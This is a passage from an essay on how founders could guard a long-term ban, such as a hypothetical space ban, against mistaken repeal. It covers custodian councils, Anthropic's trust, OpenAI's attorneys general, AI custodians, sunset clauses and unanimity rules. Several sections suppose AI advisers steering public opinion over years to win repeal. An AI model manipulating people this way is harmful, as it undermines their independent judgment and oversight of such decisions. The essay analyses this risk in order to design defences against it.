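With these numbers, (1 − m)/f must be greater than 15, which means the custodians must be more than 15 times as likely to lift a mistaken ban as a sound one. If wrongful release caused a loss of 10, a ratio above 1.5 would be enough.

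| Custodians (illustrative figures) | Chance of lifting a mistaken ban | Chance of lifting a sound ban | Ratio | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, release refused | 0 | 0 | – | 4.0 |
| Isolated, unable to follow the argument | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 6.8 |
| Exposed and steered | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 54.4 |
| Partly informed and fairly independent | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 3.2 |

Isolated custodians are much less dangerous than steered ones, but neither group can tell a sound ban from a mistaken one. The public would therefore lose less by having no custodians and refusing release. The 40% figure already reflects the advisers' verdict, so custodians who merely find the advisers convincing add no evidence.

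### Ways to hear an argument without its advocate

One compromise is to give the custodians only human-written summaries of the advisers' arguments. A few readers question the advisers at length and write the case for repeal, other readers write the case against, and the custodians see only the two documents and their authors. The persuasion experiments described earlier give this some support, since AI persuaded people best in fast, unrestricted conversation. However, the readers who question the advisers are fully exposed to their persuasion, and they decide what goes into the summary. Summaries also weaken good arguments along with bad ones. A moral argument that depends on 40 careful steps may look feeble in two pages, so this method reduces wrongful releases partly by making wrongful retention more likely.

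Staggered exposure gives groups of custodians different information and treats differences in their conclusions as evidence. Five of the 15 might see only the founding records, another five might read summaries, and the last five might talk to the advisers for a year. If only the last group wants repeal, the conversations may have influenced them in a way that a human cannot convey to others. Learning can produce the same pattern, since people who have studied a subject often disagree with people who haven't. The last group should therefore have to persuade the others without the advisers' help. If it fails, the council has a reason to wait but still does not know who is right. Each use of the method also leaves fewer unexposed custodians, and few good candidates would agree to live for years without tools that everyone else relies on.

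Jurors drawn by lot for a single decision are hard to bribe in advance, because nobody knows who they will be, and they have no office to protect afterwards. But they come from the same public that has spent 12 years with the AI advisers. If 70% of that public wants repeal, an average of 8.4 out of 12 jurors will want it before hearing any evidence. Isolating the jury for a month would weaken the effect of a recent campaign without undoing 12 years of influence. Drawing jurors only from people who had avoided the advisers would help more, although such people might have unusual values.

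Human summary seems the most promising of these, because it removes the conditions under which AI was most persuasive. A lottery solves a different problem, and could be used to choose the people who read the summaries. The number of readers who must agree is a question for the rules about unanimity.

### Yudkowsky's Last Judge

An early proposal for a custodian of this kind concerns a much larger decision. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a superintelligent AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, then acts on the wishes they would share. Because the designers might have defined this badly, Yudkowsky considers adding a Last Judge, a person who looks at the AI's predicted outcome before it happens and either lets the process continue or stops it. The judge cannot edit the outcome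 or choose another.

The limit follows from Yudkowsky's view that the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no more say in humanity's future than anyone else. A judge who could rewrite the result would be putting one person's values in place of everybody's, but a veto only allows the judge to block this particular plan.

Yudkowsky wants the AI itself to be similarly lopsided, so that it is slow to act on a "yes" and quick to respond to a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the AI cannot predict what people would want, he thinks it should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

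In the case of the space ban, a Last Judge would examine what was likely to follow repeal and could block it. The judge would still depend on an AI for the forecast and could be swayed by what it left out. The judge might also block repeal wrongly, because someone with today's values could be disgusted by a better future. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal and that some of our own practices may appal later generations.

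*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the safeguard does not make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. Nobody can yet reliably tell a good aim from one that would turn out far worse than extinction, and a judge would need a way to do so from a preview. The veto is therefore most useful against disasters that are obvious from the preview, which a subtly mistaken repeal of a space ban probably would not be.

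### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has had a custodian body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023. As Anthropic originally described it, the Trust has five members who have no financial interest in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees elect their successors. The Trust is meant to ensure that the company balances its shareholders' interests against those of the people its work affects and against its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

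The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main power comes from a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors, as its designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's stock market filing.

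Accounts differ on what else they can stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, describes a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Presumably the Trust would then act through its directors. Notice gives the Trust much less power than a veto if those directors disagree with the trustees or have too few votes.

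The Trust's visible record consists mainly of appointments. In April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment in its safety policy that many people read as a promise to pause. This was the one occasion when Anthropic loosened a prominent self-binding, and the Trust had no formal power to refuse. The first version of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before changing it, but did not require the Trust's consent.

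Anthropic also let shareholders override the Trust. It explained in 2023 that nobody is likely to get such an experiment right the first time, so a large enough supermajority could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust's power grew. This protects the company against a bad custodian, but it also means that someone seeking control could win over enough shareholders instead of the trustees.

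Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 rearranged these powers. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects and removes a majority of directors but has no vote on other shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A separate class of shares gives employees votes on a few specified questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can check the founders only as long as the employees allow it. It would become much more powerful after enough founders leave.

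### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each investigate a restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and ask a court to stop it if it diverted charitable assets from their purpose. They could not design a new structure and impose it. Their power came from supervising charities in their states, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit registered in Delaware and based in California.

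In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring went ahead that October, when Delaware's Kathleen Jennings declared that she did not object and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Under the terms, the nonprofit appoints and removes the corporation's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

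The attorneys general got these concessions without going to court, but they also allowed a significant change: the restructuring replaced OpenAI's limits on investors' earnings with ordinary shares. Both sides could describe the result as a compromise, which custodians with a credible veto often get.

This record is more impressive than the Trust's, probably because OpenAI did not appoint the attorneys general and could not dismiss them. But their mandate is less suited to a self-binding. They enforce charity law, which protects the purpose of certain assets, and they had no special competence to judge whether a model was dangerous. They are also elected officials whose successors may care less. A company may also try to renegotiate terms after a veto has worked once. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement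 should its structure make it hard to go public.

### Replacing the humans with AI

An AI custodian might avoid some of these problems. In their Forethought paper on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that stores an AI system with its original values and starts a completely reset copy whenever a difficult case arises. The copy has had no chance to drift from those values, and it needs to learn only enough to judge the case. To reduce the influence of whoever briefs it, the institution could start several copies, brief them in different ways, let some advise on how to brief the others, and then have them discuss the answer. For the space ban, the founders would store a system that understood what they meant and ask it in year 12 whether repeal was consistent with their intent.

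An AI custodian would not retire, grow tired or want money, and the founders could test it in advance on thousands of imaginary cases. The case for using one assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the intended values, which the three researchers describe as an unsolved problem. Being able to copy the system would also help attackers, because anyone who stole it could try arguments on it in private until one worked, then use only that one in public.

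A stored AI faces the same choice between ignorance and exposure as a human council. The paper suggests that a very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any input that might shift their values, but acknowledges that the extreme version would halt progress in philosophy. An AI protected this way would be excellent at reporting what was originally intended but poor at noticing the founders' mistakes. It therefore seems more useful for explaining the original purpose than for deciding whether to abandon it.

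Fin Moorhouse suggests almost the reverse in the Forethought essay on early agreements. The parties to a deal could agree at the outset to void it if a specified future model decides it was badly conceived. In a related proposal for settling bets about moral questions, the bettors would agree on the wording of the question, the date and tests of the model's fairness, openness and rigour. Such an arbiter would know far more than anyone did at the signing. Moorhouse adds that it would have no personal ties to the parties, that its biases might be easier to audit than a human judge's, and that it could have built a reputation on many similar cases.

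But if the same company trains the arbiter and the advisers on similar data, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and asking the arbiter may amount to asking the advisers again. This is common-cause persuasion, even though nobody has to persuade the arbiter. The parties would also be giving power over release to whoever trains a model that does not yet exist. Moorhouse concedes that they would have to negotiate over which model and prompt to use. Requiring several models from rival developers to agree would reduce the danger, though these models may also share errors if they learn from much the same human writing.

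Moorhouse is also wary of human custodians with real power. He observes that an enforcer strong enough to credibly hold great powers to a treaty becomes the most valuable thing in the world to capture. He thinks a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. If engineers build such an AI, the argument for human custodians becomes much weaker. Until then, humans have the modest advantage that a single software flaw or stolen copy cannot compromise all of them at once.

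### How custodians get captured

The most direct route is appointment. The Trust's members choose their own successors, but Anthropic describes them as doing so "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company a say in who checks it. That is not evidence of packing, and two recent appointees appear independent: Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A subtler risk is that successive appointments change what a body is good at. The founding trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research group on AI alignment, but Mowshowitz now considers the Trust a sound governance body, not an AI safety body.

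Custodians can also lose their independence when information is withheld from them. Trustees who learn of a decision from the company's managers see the evidence those managers select, even if all of it is true. Outsiders have had trouble checking how well the Trust guards against this. In October 2026, loops found references to an unpublished voting agreement that might bind the Trust's choice of directors, and urged Anthropic to publish it together with the trust agreement. Such secrecy would make it harder to notice if someone had captured the trustees, though it does not show that anyone has.

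Money can influence custodians' decisions without reaching the custodians. Anthropic's trustees own none of its stock, which is a sensible precaution, but they work through directors and alongside founders and employees who have a lot at stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion of the stock. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) presents the new pressure for profits as a test of the company's mission. That is still a prediction, and no custodian in either case is known to have taken a bribe or changed a decision for money.

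The only evidence on persuasion comes from the same experiments, which tested ordinary adults. Custodians chosen for their judgment and warned what to expect might resist better. But unlike the volunteers, they would face an adviser with years to study a handful of known individuals. Personal information added little to persuasion in single conversations, but nobody has tested its effect over a decade.

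Attrition is the least dramatic route and has the clearest evidence. By mid-2024 the Trust had lost Christiano, who joined a US government institute, and Jason Matheny, who left over a possible conflict of interest, and it had replaced neither. The Trust also soon lost its majority on the board. According to loops, Jay Kreps resigned from one of the Trust's four seats in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three Trust appointees on a board of six, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. This required no attack on the Trust, which could have filled the seat at any time.

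Opponents of a ban can also get it lifted by petitioning repeatedly. Suppose a council lifts a sound ban in only 1% of petitions, like the strict review in the earlier example, and its errors are independent. After 50 petitions, the chance that it has lifted the ban at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The council can guard against this by refusing to rehear a petition without new evidence, but a capable AI adviser could produce new evidence for every hearing.

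## Sunset clauses and periodic re-ratification

If a council hears every petition, opponents of a ban can try to lift it as often as they like. The founders can limit these attempts by fixing the decision dates in advance. Suppose the space treaty allows a decision on the ban only every 20 years. In year 12, the advisers and their majority would have to wait another eight years, and everyone would know when the decision was due. The founders must also settle what happens to the ban if the date passes without a decision.

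### Lapse by default or continuation by default

Under a sunset clause, a ban ends on a set date unless the parties vote to renew it (re-ratification). Under a review clause, the parties must reconsider the ban on a set date, but it stays in force unless they vote to end it. People often call both kinds of ban temporary, although one with a review clause can last forever.

If the parties fail to decide, a sunset clause risks wrongful release because it ends the ban even if the ban was sound, while a review clause risks wrongful retention because it keeps the ban even if it was mistaken. In the running example, the expected loss from a missed decision is therefore 60 under a sunset clause, the same as for automatic release, and 4 under a review clause, the same as for refusal. A sunset clause looks better if a mistaken ban would probably survive later reviews too, because the loss from keeping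 it would then be much larger.

The default also changes what a persuader has to achieve. Under a review clause, opponents of the ban need a majority for repeal, but under a sunset clause they only need to prevent a majority for renewal. If renewal takes two-thirds of the votes, just over one-third is enough to block it. An adviser could prevent renewal by confusing voters, without convincing them of anything.

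### Jefferson's 19 years and Madison's reply

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. The Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025) quotes him as saying that the earth belongs to the living in usufruct, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it yields while they live. In the extract Liberty Fund reproduces, he compares two generations to two independent nations, with only the law of nature to judge between them.

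Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years. He reasoned that a majority binds a society, and that most of the adults alive when a law is made will be dead within 19 years, so the people who made it will no longer be a majority of the living. He called enforcing a law for longer "an act of force and not of right".

This argument is about authority and applies whether the living judge well or badly. A public steered by its advisers has the same right to its own laws as any other, so the argument gives no protection against such steering. The term also depends on how long people live, so modern adults would get a longer one. If medicine stopped ageing, the founders of a ban might remain a majority indefinitely.

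Madison replied in February 1790 with both admiration and doubt (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*). He divided a society's acts into constitutions, ordinary laws, and laws containing promises that a legislature cannot revoke, such as public debts. He thought a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision might create new factions. He also thought that if the government had to be renewed by a fixed date, the country might be left without one.

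Madison argued that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. People who repel an invasion benefit several generations, and it seems fair for later ones to help pay. Similarly, if a state observes the space ban for 20 years while it is ahead, its rivals benefit from its restraint, and they would be taking advantage of that state if they let the ban lapse once they had caught up.

James Madison objected to Thomas Jefferson's proposal that laws expire every 19 years. He granted that a power to repeal laws protects people less well than a chance to reject them when they expire, because legislative procedure makes it hard to pass anything, including a repeal. But the same obstacles make it hard to pass a renewal. If the legislature failed to renew property law in time, he argued, most property rights would end, and people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight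 those who wanted a new one. He also expected the value of property to fall as the expiry date approached.

Madison preferred to let laws continue by default, inferring consent from silence until people expressly objected. He admitted that this doctrine could be dangerous but thought wise institutions could manage the danger more easily than they could manage expiry. He still liked Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation" that might stop it from imposing unjust burdens on its successors.

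For the space ban, Madison's fear of a gap between governments seems better founded than it was for the United States. A country can adopt a valid constitution after a month without one, but a month without the ban could be long enough to launch spacecraft that nobody can catch. Jefferson's case for expiry is harder to dismiss if AI systems enforce the ban, because silence is poor evidence of consent when nobody can disobey.

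### A clock that counts computation

MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea because advanced AI could make commitments enforceable indefinitely. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, he proposes that every major new law or institution contain a reauthorization clause, under which it must win approval again after a stated period, such as 20 years. He finds these clauses most compelling where nobody yet has the wisdom to know the right answer, such as on the rights of AIs, the use of space resources and possibly the governance of a project to build advanced AI.

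MacAskill also suggests measuring the period in "subjective" time, so that a law ends after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. A calendar term may be too long if AI speeds up reflection. If people and their advisers got through a century's worth of moral argument in three years and found that the ban was mistaken, a 20-year term would still keep it in place for another 17 years.

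The same term may also be too short, because parts of reflection do not speed up. People still need years to see whether an adviser's forecasts come true, and a new generation takes about 20 years to grow up. If advisers become more persuasive faster than people learn to notice when they are being steered, the renewal date could arrive when the public is least able to judge whether to renew the binding.

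A computation clock deals with the first problem better than the second. Suppose the ban ends once the world has done 20 times as much computation as it did in the treaty's first year. If the yearly amount never changes, the ban lasts 20 years. If it doubles every year, the total reaches 15 times the first year's amount after four years and 31 times after five, so the ban ends early in the fifth year. If it grows tenfold every year, the ban ends early in the third.

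Most computation has nothing to do with moral reflection. A boom in video generation would bring the vote forward without making anybody wiser, and a company that wanted the ban to end could run its data centres on pointless work. Counting only the computation spent on reflection would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what qualifies. It seems safer to hold a review when the computation clock runs out, but never before year 5 or after year 20. Inspectors would have to meter the world's data centres, which they might already be doing to enforce the ban.

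### Why states sign temporary treaties

Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have a finite duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. States choose these fixed terms deliberately, because under international law a treaty that does not mention its duration normally lasts indefinitely, with a presumption against any right to withdraw.

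States put end dates in international agreements even though many scholars of international relations would expect them not to, since states that tie their own hands make more credible promises. Barbara Koremenos explains this by uncertainty about who will gain. A government may want to cooperate now but fear that changing circumstances will turn the deal against it, and an end date limits what it can lose. When the uncertainty is great enough, she argues, states will not sign without one. Her earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) derived hypotheses from this idea and tested them on a random sample. End dates become more common as uncertainty and aversion to risk increase, and less common as they become more burdensome.

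The United States and the Soviet Union bargained at length with states that had no nuclear weapons over how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should last, and eventually compromised on a term of 25 years. When that term ended in 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely. That may have been wise for nuclear weapons, but it shows how one renewal can turn a temporary commitment into a permanent one. A treaty can prevent this by limiting each renewal to a single further term.

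Her book also mentions that when the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired in 2009, American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear sites for over a year, until its replacement, New START, came into force. Both countries wanted to continue, and the gap did no obvious lasting harm, but a gap of that length in a space ban could do irreparable harm.

Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, avoided such a gap. According to MacAskill, its members began with interim agreements. Five years later they started negotiating definitive ones, which took effect four years after that. The fact that the first agreements were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An interim arrangement can therefore achieve much of what Koremenos describes without ending suddenly.

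This evidence is a good reason to put a sunset date in the space treaty, because states that fear a permanent mistake may otherwise refuse to join. It is much less useful for predicting whether the parties will judge correctly when that date comes. The states in Koremenos's sample were protecting themselves against bad luck and hard bargains, and they expected to recognise their own interests later.

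### Automatic votes on state constitutions

American states have tried continuation by default for longer. Ballotpedia's *Rules about constitutional conventions in state constitutions* counts 14 states whose constitutions require a vote at regular intervals on whether to hold a convention to revise the constitution. If voters say no, the existing constitution stays in force and the question returns at the next interval.

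Michigan voters decide every 16 years whether to call a constitutional convention. WDET's *MI voters to decide if it’s time for a constitutional convention* (2026) explains the interval on the grounds that a serious fault in the structure of government would take a few years to appear. The share of voters in favour was 23% in 1978, 28% in 1994 and 33% in 2010. Voters rejected a convention again in November 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026). The Citizens Research Council of Michigan dates the next vote to 2042.

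Other states have been almost as reluctant. *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, a table on concon.info, lists 19 votes between 1965 and 1984, some automatic and some called by legislatures. Seven of them led to a convention, the last of them Rhode Island's in 1984. None of the 36 later votes in the table did, and Rhode Island's in 2024 and Michigan's in 2026 bring the number of votes without a convention since then to 38.

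This could mean that the constitutions are good enough. Voters can also repair them in other ways, as Michigan's did in 2022 when they added a right to abortion. But a convention puts every provision at risk at once, so people who like one provision may vote no to protect it. *Michigan elections* (House, 2026) reports that a coalition of labour, business and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million opposing the convention in that state, partly out of concern for the abortion amendment. If voters can only choose whether to reopen everything, many smaller mistakes will probably remain.

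Legislatures have also avoided asking the question or acting on the answer. Oklahoma's constitution required a vote in 1990, but the legislature refused to hold it. Voters declined to remove the requirement in 1994, and the legislature still refused. The site concon.info now lists a vote there for 6 April 2027. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, 50.6% and 54.4% of those who answered the question wanted a convention. According to the site, the legislatures exploited vague wording to require a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including those who left the question blank. A review clause for the space ban should therefore specify who calls the vote, what happens if they refuse, and how to count abstentions.

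### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Congress created it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though critics objected throughout. These renewals suggest that a sunset clause can become a formality when a powerful institution depends on the law.

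The FISA surveillance authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time in its history, after Congress failed to extend it. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republican senators joined the Democrats in early June to defeat an extension in a procedural vote. A short-term extension failed in the House on 11 June as members were leaving for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes the opposition as bipartisan.

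Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) welcomed the lapse but warned that it might be temporary. It blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he could not pass. DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026) links the failed vote to a dispute over who should temporarily run the intelligence agencies. If both are right, quarrels about other subjects helped decide whether the surveillance continued.

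Section 702 is a permission, so its lapse restrained the government, whereas the lapse of a space ban would remove a restraint. The same tactics would still work. A state that wanted the ban to end could make its vote for renewal depend on a trade concession and then refuse every offer. It would help if the treaty required a separate vote on renewal with nothing attached, and if it kept the ban in force for two more years when that vote failed to produce a decision. If the extension were long enough and were renewed at each deadlock, the sunset clause would become a review clause.

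The treaty should also define what a lapse permits. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) notes a debate over what the end of the law meant in practice. If states disagreed about whether an expired ban allowed them to launch, the most permissive reading would prevail, because other states could not call a spacecraft back once it had launched.

### How errors add up over repeated reviews

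Errors add up over scheduled reviews just as they do over repeated petitions. If a sound commitment has a 5% chance of lapsing by mistake at each of ten independent reviews, the chance that it lapses at some point is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each review has a 30% chance of catching a mistaken commitment, the chance that the mistake survives all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

More reviews therefore reduce the risk of keeping a mistaken ban but increase the risk of lifting a sound one. The table shows this tradeoff over a century, with equally spaced reviews and the last one in year 100. As before, the ban has a 40% chance of being mistaken, and lifting a sound ban causes a loss of 100. A mistaken ban causes a loss of 1 for each year it stands.

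| Reviews in 100 years | Sound ban lost | Mistaken ban survives every review | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 43.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 49% | 39.9 |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 35.8 |
| 6 | 26% | 12% | 35.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 3% | 37.0 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.1% | 45.2 |

With ten reviews, a mistaken ban lasts about 32 years on average, which adds 0.4 × 32, or about 13, to the loss. Wrongful release adds 0.6 × 0.40 × 100, or about 24. The total loss is lowest with six reviews, or one about every 17 years. This is close to Jefferson's 19 years and Michigan's 16 only by coincidence, because the result depends on made-up error rates. If the chance of losing a sound ban were 1% per review, the loss would fall to 18.7 with ten reviews and 17.6 with twenty. Making each review more accurate reduces the loss far more than adjusting the interval does, and it also makes frequent reviews safer.

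The default affects these rates. Suppose that the parties deadlock at 5% of reviews and that, when they do reach a decision, they never vote to end a sound ban and vote to end a mistaken one 30% of the time. Over ten reviews, a sunset clause gives a sound ban a 40% chance of lapsing and a mistaken one a 1.7% chance of surviving. Under a review clause, the sound ban never lapses and the mistaken one has a 3.5% chance of surviving. The sunset clause therefore makes a mistaken ban less than two percentage points more likely to end, but a sound one 40 points more likely to lapse.

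That comparison assumes reviewers catch 30% of mistakes, which the American votes give some reason to doubt. If reviewers caught only 3%, a mistaken ban would survive ten of them about 74% of the time, and there would be a stronger case for using a sunset clause to force people to pay attention.

The other weak assumption is that the reviews are independent. If the same advisers shape opinion at every review, the public may give the same answer each time. In the extreme case, ten reviews have the same effect as one, so a sound ban fails 5% of the time and a mistaken one survives 70% of the time. Repeated reviews would then be less dangerous to sound bans, but also much less useful for correcting mistaken ones. A persuader that learns from each defeat is a greater danger to sound bans. If the chance of losing a sound ban starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point at each review, the ban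 has about a 63% chance of failing within ten reviews.

### Spending and racing before the deadline

When the date is known in advance, everyone also knows when influence will be most valuable. In a simple economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the outcome is worth 100 and the rival spends y, a side that spends x has an expected net gain of 100·x/(x + y) − x. Two equally matched sides each do best by spending 25 if the other does the same. Together they spend half of what the outcome is worth, and each still has an even chance of winning.

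More frequent renewals would not obviously reduce this waste, because a 10-year renewal is worth roughly half as much as a 20-year one, so each side would spend half as much, twice as often. Keeping the date secret until shortly before the vote would prevent a final burst of spending, but it would encourage steady influence throughout the term, which is what persuasive advisers do best.

States can compete for strength as well as votes. In his Forethought essay on early agreements, Moorhouse considers what he calls staged renegotiation, in which the United States and China might at first divide only the resources they expect to be able to use within about 20 years, and commit to negotiating over the rest as that period ends. This limits the damage from a bad deal, which matters if the officials who sign it do not fully trust or understand their AI advice. He thinks a provision for review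 after 30 years may have made the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 possible.

But the side that is stronger at renegotiation will get better terms, so each has reason to spend the intervening years trying to get ahead. In Moorhouse's earlier example, the two powers compete for 10,000 units of resources. At even odds, each would accept anything above 100 units, which leaves 9,800 units of gain to divide. If one side has become 95% likely to win by the time they renegotiate, it will refuse anything below about 6,310, while the other would settle for fewer than 2. The gain shrinks to about 3,700, and the stronger side will no longer accept an equal split.

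Waiting reduces the average gain from a deal even when neither side expects to pull ahead. Suppose the odds are even today, but in 20 years one of the two countries, with equal chances of it being either, will be a 90% favourite. The gain from a deal will then be about 6,000 in either case, compared with 9,800 now. Moorhouse also warns that the prospect of expiry might unravel the original agreement. A state that expects the others to start racing in year 18 has a reason to start in year 17, and rivals who foresee this have a reason to start even earlier. Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a related worry about its expiry dates.

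One repair is to keep the parties' relative strength constant during the term. Moorhouse describes an arrangement in which they grow at matching rates and respond to small violations before either can gain a decisive lead. This works only if they can observe each other's capabilities, and he concedes that a state might build the crucial technology in secret.

Another repair is to reduce how much depends on any single date. Moorhouse suggests capping the share of future resources that people can commit in early deals, at perhaps 10% of an individual's claim. Similarly, a space treaty could allow each review to open at most 1% of the reachable star systems. If the harm is proportional to the share opened, one wrongful release would cause at most a hundredth of the harm of opening them all at once, and there would be much less to gain by spending or racing before each vote. However, correcting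 a mistaken ban would take many reviews, and the cap would fail if the first 1% gave its owners enough power to seize the rest.

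## Requiring everyone to agree

If a majority vote or a council can lift a ban, a persuader needs to win over only some of the people involved. The founders could make this harder by requiring everyone to agree before the ban ends. Under the space treaty, "everyone" might mean every state, every person or every member of a panel. A single refusal would keep the ban in place, so wrongful release should become rare and wrongful retention common. How well the rule works depends on why people refuse and whether one influence can reach all of them.

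### The case for universal consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for unanimity in their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which later votes she will win. If a decision needs less than everyone's agreement, she may end up in the minority and suffer its effects without compensation. Buchanan and Tullock call these losses external costs. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because each person can then block any decision that would harm her.

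Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, gives the example of many owners drilling into one oil pool. An owner with newer equipment than most may want collective limits on drilling, but a majority may set quotas that favor its own members over him. Only a veto protects him completely. Change is still possible when everyone has a veto, because those who gain can pay those who lose. For example, people living near a smoky factory could pay a tax that compensates its owners for installing a machine to reduce the smoke. If no such payment could win everyone's agreement, even with costless bargaining, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the external cost was only apparent, not real.

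Under the space treaty, large states that wanted to divide up the stars would have to offer something to a small state with no rockets. This is an advantage of unanimity, but it protects only those who have a vote. If the ban is justified because repeal would harm people not yet born, a deal that satisfies every living party makes it easier to lift the ban when it should stay in place.

The argument also depends on its starting point. Buchanan and Tullock begin with people acting privately and ask what it takes to impose a collective decision on them. But a ban enforced on everyone is already a collective decision. If lifting it requires unanimity, anyone it wrongs bears an external cost for as long as one other person refuses. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning therefore supports unanimity for adopting the ban, and perhaps for renewing it, at least as strongly as for lifting it. If renewal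 needed unanimity, however, any one state could end the ban by refusing to renew it. Rae (1975) argues more broadly against the ideal of government by consent, holding that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others and that a universal right of consent is impossible.

### Bargaining and holdouts

Buchanan and Tullock accept only one reason for requiring less than unanimity, which is that agreement takes time and effort. They explain why in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. A deal that benefits everyone creates a gain to divide, and each party hides how much it wants the deal in order to get a larger share. Under unanimity, each party can withhold the entire gain from the others. When there are only two parties, one that refuses can see that it is partly to blame for the failure, but in a larger group each party feels less responsible and is slower to make concessions.

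Suppose nine states would all benefit from ending a mistaken ban, but each holds out for a fifth of the total gain. Their demands add up to 180% of the gain, so the ban stays even though every state wants it gone. Buchanan and Tullock expect rational parties to reach an agreement eventually, but perhaps only after losing more through bargaining than they gain from the agreement.

Relaxing the unanimity rule slightly can help a great deal. In some towns, property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules if 20% of those in the area object, so the applicant needs the other 80% to consent or stay silent. An owner who turns down a reasonable offer may find too few neighbours willing to join the protest, and get nothing. Requiring eight of nine states to agree would weaken a lone holdout in the same way, because the others could go ahead without it.

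Buchanan and Tullock also expect bargaining to take more time and effort among people who differ sharply. Such people have the most to fear from being outvoted, so they most want a veto, even though vetoes make it especially hard for them to reach agreement. The parties to a civilizational ban would be in this position. Buchanan and Tullock's usual remedy is to make decisions in the smallest group affected, but a ban on claiming the stars has to bind everyone who could reach them. Their analysis of bargaining suggests a more useful remedy: dividing a large decision into small ones. The 1% cap on what each review may open would do this, leaving a holdout much less to bargain for.

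### A panel of nine

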